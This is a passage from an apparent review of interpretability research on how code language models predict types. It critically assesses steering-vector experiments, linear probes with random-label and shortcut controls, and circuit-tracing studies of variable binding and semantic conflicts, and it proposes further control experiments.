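Averaged over the seven rows, accuracy on Python prompts was 43% with the foreign vector and 50% with their own, and accuracy on TypeScript prompts was 46% and 48%. Lucchetti and Guha call the foreign vectors nearly as effective. That description fits the sets with renamed types but overstates the result for the sets with all edits, where accuracy with the foreign vector was nine points lower in one direction and seventeen in the other. In 2025, Lucchetti and Guha repeated the test on all five models and again found comparable accuracy.

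The transfer is good evidence against some simple explanations, such as that the vector raises the probability of particular Python type names. Such a vector would be of little use in TypeScript, which uses `string` where Python uses `str`, and `number` where Python uses `int` or `float`.

For renamed variables, though, the Python vector corrected only 20% of the TypeScript failures, compared with 26% for the random vector. The TypeScript vector corrected 24% of the Python failures, compared with 17% for the random vector. So in the 1B model, transfer gave a modest benefit in only one direction for the edit that most directly involves names.

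Transfer between the two languages could also come from shared features unrelated to types, such as odd names or unusually few annotations. If the editing tool inserts placeholders such as `Type0` in both languages, a vector that counteracts placeholders would transfer, and it should transfer particularly well when the tool has renamed types, as it does here. Probes offer separate evidence on whether a model represents types similarly in the two languages.

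When Lucchetti and Guha switch languages, they keep the kind of edit the same, so they test a vector from renamed types only on prompts with renamed types. But if, as they hypothesize, every edit keeps the same mechanism from activating, a vector from deleted annotations should also correct failures from renamed types, and vice versa. Testing this would take little extra work because the vectors already exist. If each vector worked only for its own kind of edit, we should conclude that steering makes several separate corrections rather than switching on one mechanism.

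### What the comparison with fine-tuning can tell us

In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha judged their steering accuracy by comparing it with that of fine-tuning, which they treat as an upper bound on how well the model can do the task. They fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on the Python programs with renamed types and tested it after each of five passes over the data. Within one pass, the model reached the accuracy that steering had achieved on new programs.

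Lucchetti and Guha see the similar accuracy of steering and fine-tuning as a further sign that steering targets the part of the model responsible for predicting types. This doesn't really follow, because two methods can reach the same accuracy through different mechanisms. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can teach it something new, such as never to answer with a placeholder.

The choice of edit also limits what we can learn from fine-tuning, because steering already corrected 90% of the Python failures from renamed types and left little room to do better. Fine-tuning on renamed variables, where steering corrected 24%, would be more useful. If fine-tuning corrected 70% on new programs, the programs would evidently contain much more information about the types than the steered model uses. If it also corrected only about 24%, it would be more plausible that renaming had removed the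 only good evidence in most of those programs. Neither result would show that the original model had a dormant ability, but either would make the low score for renamed variables easier to interpret.

### Steering on other tasks

Steering is generally less reliable than the results on types might suggest. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or mentioning machine learning. They used 50 prompts and a wide range of steering strengths and, as in the experiments on types, left out cases in which the model already showed the concept. With difference-of-means vectors, 16% to 22% of attempts gave a coherent answer that showed the concept. The lowest figure was for Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, one of the five models that Lucchetti and Guha steered in 2025.

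We can't compare these rates directly with the 50% to 60% for types, because Fan and colleagues' average includes steering strengths that are too low or too high, whereas Lucchetti and Guha report the best starting layer. But strength matters in both studies. As Fan and colleagues increased it, success rose and then fell, and the useful range differed a great deal between concepts. Lucchetti and Guha add each vector at its original length, so a low score, as for renamed variables, could mean that the model lacks the information or that the vector was too weak or too strong for that edit. A failure to steer is therefore poor evidence that no mechanism exists.

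Fan and colleagues found that concepts about surface form, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to induce, at 9% to 12% for the same vectors. More abstract concepts reached 20% to 30%. These results don't show that types are abstract to the model, even though steering works well for them. Fan and colleagues classify concepts by what appears in the output, while the dispute about types concerns which parts of the input the model uses. A vector can also encode something abstract that is unrelated to types, such as that the code looks normal.

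Their most useful idea for this debate may be predicting whether steering will work. They trained a classifier on activations at the first few generated tokens to tell whether an attempt would fall short, succeed or overshoot. On concepts it hadn't seen, it scored about 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that weighs the three outcomes equally. For types, one could try to predict which failing prompts steering corrects from a single number, the gap between the right type's probability and the wrong one's before steering. If that gap predicts nearly all the results, the vector is mostly changing answers where the two types were already close. If steering also corrects many prompts on which the model ranked the right type far down its list, it must be doing something more.

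Later work by Rahman and colleagues, including Guha, examined a simpler kind of steering, towards particular programming languages and libraries. They found it easier to steer towards common targets such as Python and NumPy than towards rarer ones such as Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. In a test on plotting libraries, stronger vectors increased the use of the target library but eventually made the code repetitive or incomplete. These vectors seem to strengthen a preference for a particular output, so the results can be explained without supposing that the model works out from the prompt that NumPy is the right answer.

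Steering on types differs from this because the right output changes with each program, and the 2024 analysis by type found no advantage for common types. So the vector doesn't just make `str` more likely. It could still make a class of answers more likely, such as types that occur in ordinary code rather than names that look machine-made.

Rahman and colleagues also chose the layer on half of their prompts and measured success on the other half, which avoids the bias of picking the best layer on the test set. However, they report no random-vector baseline, so it is harder to tell how much of their effect would come from adding any vector of the same size.

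### What else the vector could contain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites recent calls for claims in this field to be falsifiable and reproducible. For the type-prediction mechanism, this requires experiments whose results would differ if the vector did something else. At least three alternatives are still possible.

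The vector may suppress invented names. When the tool renames types, the model might answer `Type0` or `Type1`, and steering it away from such names would let the right type come first. This would explain the high accuracy on renamed types, the low accuracy on renamed variables and the transfer between languages. It can't be the whole explanation, because the computed vectors also beat the random ones by 10 to 38 points when annotations are deleted, which introduces no new names.

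For deleted annotations, the vector may represent that the file is thoroughly annotated. A model may predict a vague annotation for the blank when the file contains few others, and the vector could reverse that effect. More generally, the vector may represent that the code looks familiar, an explanation that would apply to every edit. The model might then rely more on memorised code or on the remaining names, and either could restore the right type without any analysis of how the code uses the value.

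One could test for familiarity with a control that Lucchetti and Guha don't describe, although their search procedure already produces the material for it. Before the search reaches a failing prompt, it often passes through edited programs that the model still gets right. Call such a program $p^\circ$. The difference that goes into the steering vector then splits in two:

$$A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-) = \big(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^\circ)\big) + \big(A_\ell(p^\circ) - A_\ell(p^-)\big).$$

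The first part is the effect of edits that leave the answer right, and the second is the change from a right answer to a wrong one. Averaging each part separately gives two vectors, which should be scaled to the same length before testing. If the first vector corrects as many failures as the second, steering works largely by undoing the unusual appearance of the code. If only the second corrects many failures, familiarity is a poor explanation for why steering works. The second vector still contains some effect of editing, because $p^-$ has more edits than $p^\circ$. One could reduce this effect by also using programs that the model gets right after every edit, which the search discards.

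If steering turned out to work by making code look familiar, that wouldn't refute Lucchetti and Guha. They think unusual code keeps the type-prediction mechanism from activating, so making the code look familiar could activate it. But it could equally activate recall, so successful steering would no longer favour the mechanism over recall.

Steering prompts that the model already gets right would also be a useful test. If the vector engages a reliable analysis, adding it should leave most of those answers unchanged, and subtracting it should make many of them wrong. Another good test would use programs that the model got wrong before any edit. If steering corrected those mistakes where the code determines the type, it would be fixing natural errors and not only undoing the effects of an editing tool.

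None of these experiments directly tests whether the steered model infers the type from how the program uses the value. A direct test could use pairs of programs like the two versions of `tag(n, k)`, one returning `n.upper() * k` and the other `k.upper() * n`. Suppose the model answers `int` for `n` in both, which is wrong in the first and right in the second. The programs use the same names and other words, and the same steering vector is applied to both, so only the roles of the variables differ. A vector that makes the model analyse the program should change the first answer to `str` and leave the second alone, while one that only pushes the model away from its current answer would tend to change both.

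## Reading types from activations with probes

A model that writes the wrong type may still encode the right one in its activations. Steering tests this only indirectly. A probe, a small classifier that reads a type from the activations, tests it more directly and without changing the model. Gorgone and Carcassi's *TypeProbe*, from July 2026, probes for types in Java and Python. Its best scores are very high, but what they mean depends a lot on what other information a probe could be using.

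### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, one runs the model on many programs whose types are known and saves the activation $h$ of a chosen token at one layer. A linear probe then gives each type $t$ a score,

$$s_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a vector and $b_t$ a number, and predicts the type with the highest score. Training adjusts $w_t$ and $b_t$ until the predictions fit the training programs. The accuracy that counts is the accuracy on other programs, and repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the model the type is easiest to read.

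Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with $w_{\text{int}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{str}} = (0, 1)$ and both $b_t$ equal to zero. An activation of (3, 1) scores 3 for `int` and 1 for `str`, so the probe predicts `int`. For (0.5, 2) it predicts `str`. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the probe still only computes a weighted sum for each type. It can't follow a variable from one line to the next, so if it can predict the type from the activation at a token far from the evidence for that type, the model must have moved the information to that token.

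A more powerful probe would make that inference much weaker. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task if the activations preserve all the information in the input. For example, a large network given the activations of every token could reconstruct the program and infer the types itself, so it would score well even if the code model had never computed a type.

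### Random labels and selectivity

Even a linear probe can memorise which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an English language model called ELMo. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word. To measure this, they built a control task with the same 45 labels, but gave each word in the vocabulary one random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can only learn the control task by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

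| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network also learned nearly all of the nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

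There are reasonable objections to this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises it for giving each word one label everywhere, which rewards pure memorisation, whereas a real tagger has to decide from the sentence whether "love" is a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so it depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. Comparing selectivity between two models is therefore risky, since one of them may simply make words easier to tell apart.

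The random-label control in *TypeProbe* is easier to interpret but less demanding. With eight types, chance accuracy is 12.5%, and the probe trained on random labels does about that well. A selectivity of 84 therefore means an accuracy of about 96.5%, and the highest possible selectivity is 87.5. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2% on its control because each word kept its random label from training to testing. If the random labels follow no pattern that carries over to new programs, subtracting the control accuracy removes little more than the accuracy expected from guessing. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but that would be too generous with this control, because a probe that recognised strings by their quotation marks would also get a nearly perfect score.

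### Syntax was easier to read than meaning

Earlier probes of code models mostly looked for syntax, and found it. *AST-Probe* (2022) introduced a way to recover a program's syntax tree from the activations. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested eight properties, most of them on Java code. Their linear probes beat simple baselines at placing a token in the syntax tree, telling whether a variable was declared before its use, and detecting whether data flows from one token to another. The probes did much worse at separating correct from incorrect solutions to a programming problem, barely beating a classifier based only on which word fragments occur in the code. BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, did about as well on this task as the code models. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that code models lacked a deeper understanding of what code means,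 though the models they tested were small, with at most about 400 million parameters.

Types are somewhere between these two. A type can be clear from a single token, as in `x = 7`, or depend on a chain of calls. A high score on types is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the chains were.

### One program and three questions

Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 programs each in Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They trained linear probes on the residual streams of SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). The three probing tasks were to predict the type of a function's argument, the type of its result, and which function fits.

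This small program, made up for illustration, shows how much the questions differ:

```
def shout(a):
    return a.upper()

def half(b):
    return b / 2

value = 7
result = half(value)
```

The argument of `half` in the last line is `value`, an `int`. A reader can tell this from the line above alone, where `value` is set to 7. Working out the type of `result` takes more work, because the reader has to find the definition of `half`, notice the division, and know that dividing integers in Python gives a `float`. To decide which function fits `value`, the reader has to work out what both functions require. `shout` would crash on an integer, so `half` is the right choice.

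In the annotated version, the second function would begin `def half(b: int) -> float`, so a model can copy the argument and result types from the text instead of inferring them. Java programs also contain these types. Unannotated Python is therefore the hardest of the three forms and the most relevant to type prediction.

### Arguments are readable, results much less so

The first row gives the main selectivity scores for unannotated Python, and the second gives those for probes transferred from unannotated Python to Java.

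| What the probe predicts | SantaCoder 1.1B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 84 | 85 |
| Argument type, tested on Java | 47 | 73 |
| Argument type, names contradict types | 61 | 76 |
| Result type | 44 | 40 |
| Which function fits | 12 | 4 |

A linear probe predicts argument types with 96.5% accuracy in SantaCoder and 97.5% in CodeLlama, although nothing in the code states them. For result types, its accuracy is about 56.5% and 52.5%, more than four times what guessing would give. Its accuracy in predicting the choice of function is close to chance.

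We should expect this order if the models do the easy steps but often don't do the hard ones. We should also expect it if the probes depend on local cues, because the argument's type is likely to be visible nearby and the result's type is not. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The model may store it at a different token or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may not work out which function fits until it has to write one.

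CodeLlama's probes transfer to Java much better than SantaCoder's, with accuracies of about 85.5% and 59.5%. A probe that works in a language it wasn't trained on must rely on something the model represents similarly in both languages. Most of what CodeLlama's probe learned about argument types carries over, while a good deal of what SantaCoder's learned seems to be specific to Python. The models differ in training as well as size, so comparing these two isn't enough to show that larger models share more between languages. CodeLlama also did slightly worse than SantaCoder on results and on the choice of function.

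The probes work best around the middle of each model, at layers 11 to 13 of SantaCoder's 24 and layers 14 to 18 of CodeLlama's 32, depending on the question and the language. For result types, the best layer in SantaCoder is 12 for Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python. In CodeLlama it is 14, 17 and 18 respectively, so only CodeLlama's results fit the idea that a model needs more layers when the code states fewer types.

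### When the names contradict the types

Gorgone and Carcassi also gave variables names that suggest the wrong type, as if the integer in the example were called `text`. Selectivity for argument types then fell from 84 to 61 in SantaCoder and from 85 to 76 in CodeLlama. The probe's error rate rose from about 3.5% to 26.5% for SantaCoder and from 2.5% to 11.5% for CodeLlama.

The probes were still right about 73.5% and 88.5% of the time. If the activations contained only what the names suggest, the probes would have been wrong nearly every time and selectivity would have fallen below zero, so most of what they read must come from something other than the name. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the surface-cue hypothesis, at least for argument types in programs like these. But names clearly matter too, because a misleading name makes the type harder to read even when the value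 and its use stay the same.

The loss of accuracy could come from the model or from the probe. Suppose an activation has one component for the variable's type and another for what its name suggests. If ordinary names tend to agree with the types, a probe trained on code with ordinary names will give weight to both components, because both help predict the type. When the names contradict the types, the name component pushes the probe towards a wrong answer, even if the type component is unchanged. The model might then still be able to distinguish a variable's type from what its name suggests.

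One can check this by training another probe on programs where names and types vary independently, so that names don't help it predict types. If its accuracy on contradictory names rose back to about 96%, the model's activations would still encode the type, and the original drop would have come from the first probe's reliance on names. If accuracy stayed near 74%, the misleading name would have changed the model's representation of the type, which is much closer to what seems to go wrong when a code model fails after renaming.

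### The form of a literal may give the type away

A literal is a value written directly in the code, such as `7`, `7.0`, `"seven"` or `True`. Its form alone shows its type, since a decimal point means `float` and quotation marks mean `str`. The easiest way to put values in a short generated program is to write them as literals, so a probe that seems to detect inferred types may only be detecting punctuation.

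This is a familiar problem with probes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that appears to find grammatical categories in a language model but may instead be identifying individual words, since most words belong mainly to one category. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the prompt's activations to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than random guessing. Length is a sensible baseline for that probe because any accuracy it can explain is not evidence of anything deeper in the activations.

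For types, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier given only the characters of the literal and no activations. If it got 96% of argument types right, the selectivity of 84 would show that the literal's form is still readable in the middle layers, not that the model inferred a type. If the probe reads a later mention of `value`, the result would still show that the model linked that mention to the line where `value` was assigned, which is a small part of type inference.

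Transfer between languages doesn't rule out this explanation. Java and Python use the same syntax for whole numbers, decimals and double-quoted strings, so a probe that had learned to recognise literals in Python would probably work on many Java programs. The poor results for function choice fit the explanation quite well, because no literal shows which function to use.

The result type is a better test because it doesn't have to match any literal in the call. But if functions that take an integer often return an integer, a probe can still often be right by predicting that the result has the same type as the argument. The baseline for the 56.5% and 52.5% should therefore be the accuracy of the best guess from the argument's type. Only accuracy above that baseline would be evidence that the model worked out what the function does.

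A control designed around the suspected shortcut would be more informative than random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which hidden states go with success on a question. Success rates vary with a state's position in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe that relies only on position does equally well with real and shuffled labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

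To do the same for types, one would shuffle the types among programs whose literals have the same form. Writing $F$ for the form of the literal, the new selectivity would be

$$\text{Sel}_F = \text{Acc}(\text{real types}) - \text{Acc}(\text{types shuffled within each } F).$$

If every quoted literal in the data goes with `str`, shuffling within that group changes nothing. The control probe then does as well as the real one and $\text{Sel}_F$ is zero. That wouldn't prove that the model ignores everything but literals, only that the programs can't show otherwise. One needs programs in which the same literal leads to different types:

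```
a = 7
b = str(a)
```

Here `a` is an integer and `b` is a string, and the only literal is `7`. A probe that reads `int` at later mentions of `a` and `str` at later mentions of `b` can't get both types from the literal or from the mere presence of the word `str`. A high score across many such programs, with names assigned at random and line order varied, would be much better evidence of inference.

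### What the scores leave open

Gorgone and Carcassi describe the structure they found as only partly robust to changed names and to syntax differences between the languages. This seems right for SantaCoder, whose selectivity drops by 37 points when its probe is applied to Java, but it may slightly understate CodeLlama's robustness.

They also corrected a tokenisation fault. Such faults can seriously distort probing results because a probe reads the activations of particular tokens. If a model's tokenizer splits a name or literal differently in two sets of programs, the probe may read a different part of the expression in each, or the split itself may reveal the type. In a comparison between languages, this could make two representations look more or less alike than they are.

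The probe also covers only eight types, while real Python projects contain tens of thousands. It can distinguish `int` from `str`, but it can't show whether a model would identify `Config` in a file it has never seen. Steering avoids this limit because the model can answer with any type it can generate.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe that passed every control above would show that the model computes types, but not that it uses them to produce its answer.

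*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision model that counts objects in images. A probe could read the count accurately from certain tokens in the last layer, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although the probe could read little about the count there. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore not necessarily the layer where the model uses the information.

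*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses, for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. It splits the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then ranks the features by how closely they match the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. A probe for types could likewise depend largely on features that the rest of the model does not use.

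The latent-computation hypothesis predicts that when a model fails on a prompt, its activations contain readable information that it does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests this directly on a task where the model must pick one of many candidate values. When the model answered wrongly, a linear probe trained only on such cases could still read the correct value from the last layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate for guessing.

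The same test would suit Lucchetti and Guha's failing prompts. One could train a probe on the original prompts and apply it to the edited versions. If the probe predicted `dict` in the program where StarCoderBase-1B predicted `Repository`, the model would have represented the right type but failed to use it. If the probe also predicted `Repository`, the error would have happened earlier, when the model formed its representation of the type. Training on the original prompts matters because a probe trained on the failures might learn to combine leftover clues that the model itself never combines.

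### From readable to usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At every layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the correct digit from the last token's activation, and whether the model itself could use that activation. For the second test, they gave the model a prompt containing only the question, without the program, replaced its last token's activation with the one from the original run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model then wrote the correct digit, the activation must have contained the answer in a form that those layers could use, since they had no access to the code.

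In the plain Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the models Lucchetti and Guha steered, the answer became readable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across sixteen models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth. These averages exclude programs on which the answer was never both readable and usable at the same layer.

Their comparison of equivalent programs is even closer to the problem of renaming. One program in each pair had a loop, and the other spelled out the same steps line by line. A probe could read the correct answer at about the same depth in both, but the programs differed in what happened between that point and the point where the model could use the answer. Probe results can therefore be similar for two equivalent programs even when the model answers them differently. If renaming a variable works in the same way, a probe might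 find the right type on most failing prompts without revealing much about why the model failed.

The test for usability may be too strict. A model normally keeps access to the earlier tokens, and later layers may use a half-finished result together with the code. The test removes the code, so some activations may fail even though they would have worked in the original program. This could matter a lot for filling in types, because the model may still be looking up a name such as `Config` in the file at a late layer.

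### Comparing the probes with steering

Probing and steering results both point to the middle layers. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes do best at layers 11 to 13 of 24 in SantaCoder, and Lucchetti and Guha settled on layers 10 to 14 of 24 for steering StarCoderBase-1B, a model of about the same size from the same research project. But Troshin and Chirkova found that middle layers were usually best for syntax, variable scope and data flow too, so this overlap doesn't show that probing and steering identify the same mechanism.

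Both methods also suggest that models represent types in a way that is partly shared across languages. The probes transferred between Python and Java on short generated programs, and the steering vectors transferred between Python and TypeScript on real files with a missing annotation. Together, these results make it less likely that the sharing is specific to one pair of languages, but similar literals could partly explain the probes' transfer, and similar placeholder names could partly explain the steering vectors' transfer.

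The weaknesses of the two methods are nearly opposite. A probe is specific to types but doesn't show that the model uses them. Steering changes what the model writes, but the vector may not be specific to types. Combining them on the same prompts would therefore tell us more than either does alone. If a linear probe reads the activation at the steered layer, adding the steering vector $v$ changes its score for type $t$ to

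$$w_t \cdot (h + v) + b_t = s_t + w_t \cdot v.$$

The change, $w_t \cdot v$, is the same for every program, so steering can't raise the probe's score for `float` in one program and `str` in another depending on which is right. If steering corrects the predictions for both programs, either the right type already had the highest probe score, or close to it, at that layer, or later layers computed it.

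A probe could tell these cases apart. The test would use failing prompts that steering corrects, and apply the probe at the steered layer before adding the vector and at every later layer with and without it. If the probe already finds the right type before steering, the model had computed the type and the vector helped it use the result. If the right type appears only in later layers, and only with the vector, steering set off a step that the model had skipped. That step could still be a lookup of a surviving name, so the test would need programs in which only the variable's use gives the type.

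## The search for the components that do the computation

Steering and probes both point to the middle layers, but this doesn't show what the model does there. To show that a model works out types from use, one would have to find the parts that do this and identify what each contributes. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which then transform each token's vector separately.

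### Four steps from use to type

Take the function `tag` again, with the type of `n` missing:

```
def tag(n: ____, k):
    return n.upper() * k
```

A model that derives the type from use has to do four things:

1. Link the `n` in the body to the argument `n`, and not to some other `n` in the file.
2. Collect the operations on it, here a call to `.upper()`.
3. Combine what the operations require. `.upper()` allows `str` and `bytes`, and Python can multiply either by an integer, so the model still has to pick the more common one.
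4. Write `str` at the gap.

The model reads code from left to right, which restricts where this can happen. When it processes the `n` in `n.upper()`, it hasn't reached `.upper()`, so the vector for that `n` can't contain anything about the method. The model can first combine information about `n` and the method at the token `upper`.

Activation patching means running a model on two prompts and copying an activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied activation carries information that affects the answer.

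*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of a model's network of computations that underlies its behaviour on a specific task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else to see whether the behaviour remains, and by switching off only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Following a variable to its value

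The first step has the best evidence. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 16 assignments and a final query. A shortened example looks like this:

```
k=2
d=7
j=k
w=j
#w:
```

The right answer is 2, because `w` leads to `j` and `j` to `k`. The chains were one to four steps long, and every program also contained irrelevant assignments such as `d=7`.

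The model learned the task in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56% because it found a shortcut: answering with the number on the first or second line. Much later in training it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To find out how the trained model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, say from 2 to 5, and patched activations from the changed program into the original run. If a patch made the model answer 5, that activation carried the number. In most programs, the number moved from one assignment to the next in layers 6 to 9 of 12, mostly through a handful of attention heads. But in four-step chains the researchers could not trace it past the second assignment, so even this small mechanism is not fully mapped.

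They also found that the model stores names and numbers in separate parts of its activations. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87% of the time.

The finished model still uses the shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, it usually sends that number straight to the last token in an early layer, and it follows the chain only when the shortcut would fail. This behaviour can't be seen from its test accuracy. A code model could likewise predict types from names when names suffice and by analysing use otherwise.

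Training also strongly favoured the general method in this small model, because the shortcut failed on nearly half of its programs. OptTyper's results show that names are a much better shortcut for predicting types, so a code model may gain less from learning to analyse how variables are used.

Wu and colleagues describe two studies that found evidence of binding in larger models too. Davies and colleagues traced the retrieval of variables' values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one block of neurons. Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model in two families tags a thing and its attribute with matching vectors. The code models in the steering experiments can therefore probably link a variable's occurrences, although that alone wouldn't give them its type.

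### A circuit that tells a set from a string

The closest thing to a type circuit comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. In one task, a program begins with `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When `current` appears again later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The variable has the same name in every example, so the model can't infer the type from the name.

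Gao and colleagues describe a two-step method. First, an attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to a token that carries this name and copies information from it to the last token.

This mechanism uses the name only to locate the other place where it appears, so it should still work after renaming, provided the new name is the same in both places. It could have trouble with a name like `__tmp0`, which a tokenizer may split into several pieces, because the first head would then have to copy more than one token. This failure of step 1 would look just like reliance on the meaning of the old name.

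The task is also easier than predicting the type of an argument. Here the first line makes the type nearly explicit, whereas an argument has no starting value, so the model has to infer its type from how the function later uses it. The output in this task is a method or operator rather than a type name.

Gao and colleagues are less sure of their circuit for the set-or-string task than of the one that closes quotation marks. They say only that they believe the model works this way, based on inspecting the circuit. A good way to check a proposed circuit is to see whether it predicts new mistakes, as they did for a third circuit. That circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the brackets so far. An average gets diluted in a long text, so the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

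One could do the same for the type circuit by assigning `current` a set and later a string. The program would then contain two `current` tokens, and a model that copies from both, or from the wrong one, should make errors that type analysis would avoid.

Gao and colleagues find circuits by pruning the model, deleting parts for as long as the rest still does the task. A more general objection to this method comes from a replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which found that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. In one test, the model had to do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

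In another of its tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training examples for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Pruning often found only this rule, which always fails when both names have the same gender, although the full model got 81% of such examples right.

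These tests used English sentences and deleted parts of the model by setting them to zero. Gao and colleagues instead set deleted parts to their average value, and they also checked their descriptions of individual parts with activation patching. So the objection doesn't refute the set-or-string circuit, but it is a reason to want patching results from the unpruned model.

### Collecting evidence from the code

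For step 2, the best evidence comes from programs in which the words and the code disagree. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. The first version has names and comments that fit the code. The second changes a word, such as "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead. The researchers then asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including CodeLlama, what each program outputs.

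Accuracy was on average 39.7 percentage points lower when words and code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading words suggested. Each pair had to produce a conflict in at least one of the models, so, as with Lucchetti and Guha's failing prompts, this figure isn't a rate for ordinary code.

To trace the cause, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched activations between the versions, one token and layer at a time. They measured the effect with a recovery score. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers one of the two candidate answers, the score is in essence

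$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{dest}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{dest}}},$$

where the source is the run that supplies the activation and the destination is the run that receives it. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to that of the source.

| Where they patched | Median best layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
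| Intermediate tokens with a clear effect | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are nearly guaranteed, because patching the changed word in an early layer amounts to changing the word, and patching the last token in a late layer amounts to copying the answer. The middle row is more informative. Between the two ends, a typical run had only one token with a clear effect, which suggests that models gather this kind of evidence at a few specific places in the code.

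Their example, from Qwen2.5 7B, is a program that tests whether a number is even. Changing a cue word to "odd" altered the activation at the `0` in the code's parity test, and that activation affected the answer. So the activation at a code token can be affected by a misleading word elsewhere. The same could happen with types. The activation at `upper` might reflect the type that the variable's name suggests as well as the type that the method requires, so an effect at that token wouldn't by itself show that the model is analysing how the variable is used.

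A model might also react to the bare word `upper`, even in a comment. For 106 Python concepts, such as the `for` loop, *CSP-Atlas* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small 8-layer model into those that respond to the concept, to the keyword alone, or to both. It doesn't intervene on the neurons, so it can't show which ones the model's output depends on. The same sorting would be useful for method names such as `upper`.

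### Combining the evidence and writing the answer

Step 3 has the least direct evidence. The most relevant comparison is arithmetic, where a model must also combine several pieces of information into one answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The form made a large difference. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, solved 73% of the multiplications in Python but 21% in symbols.

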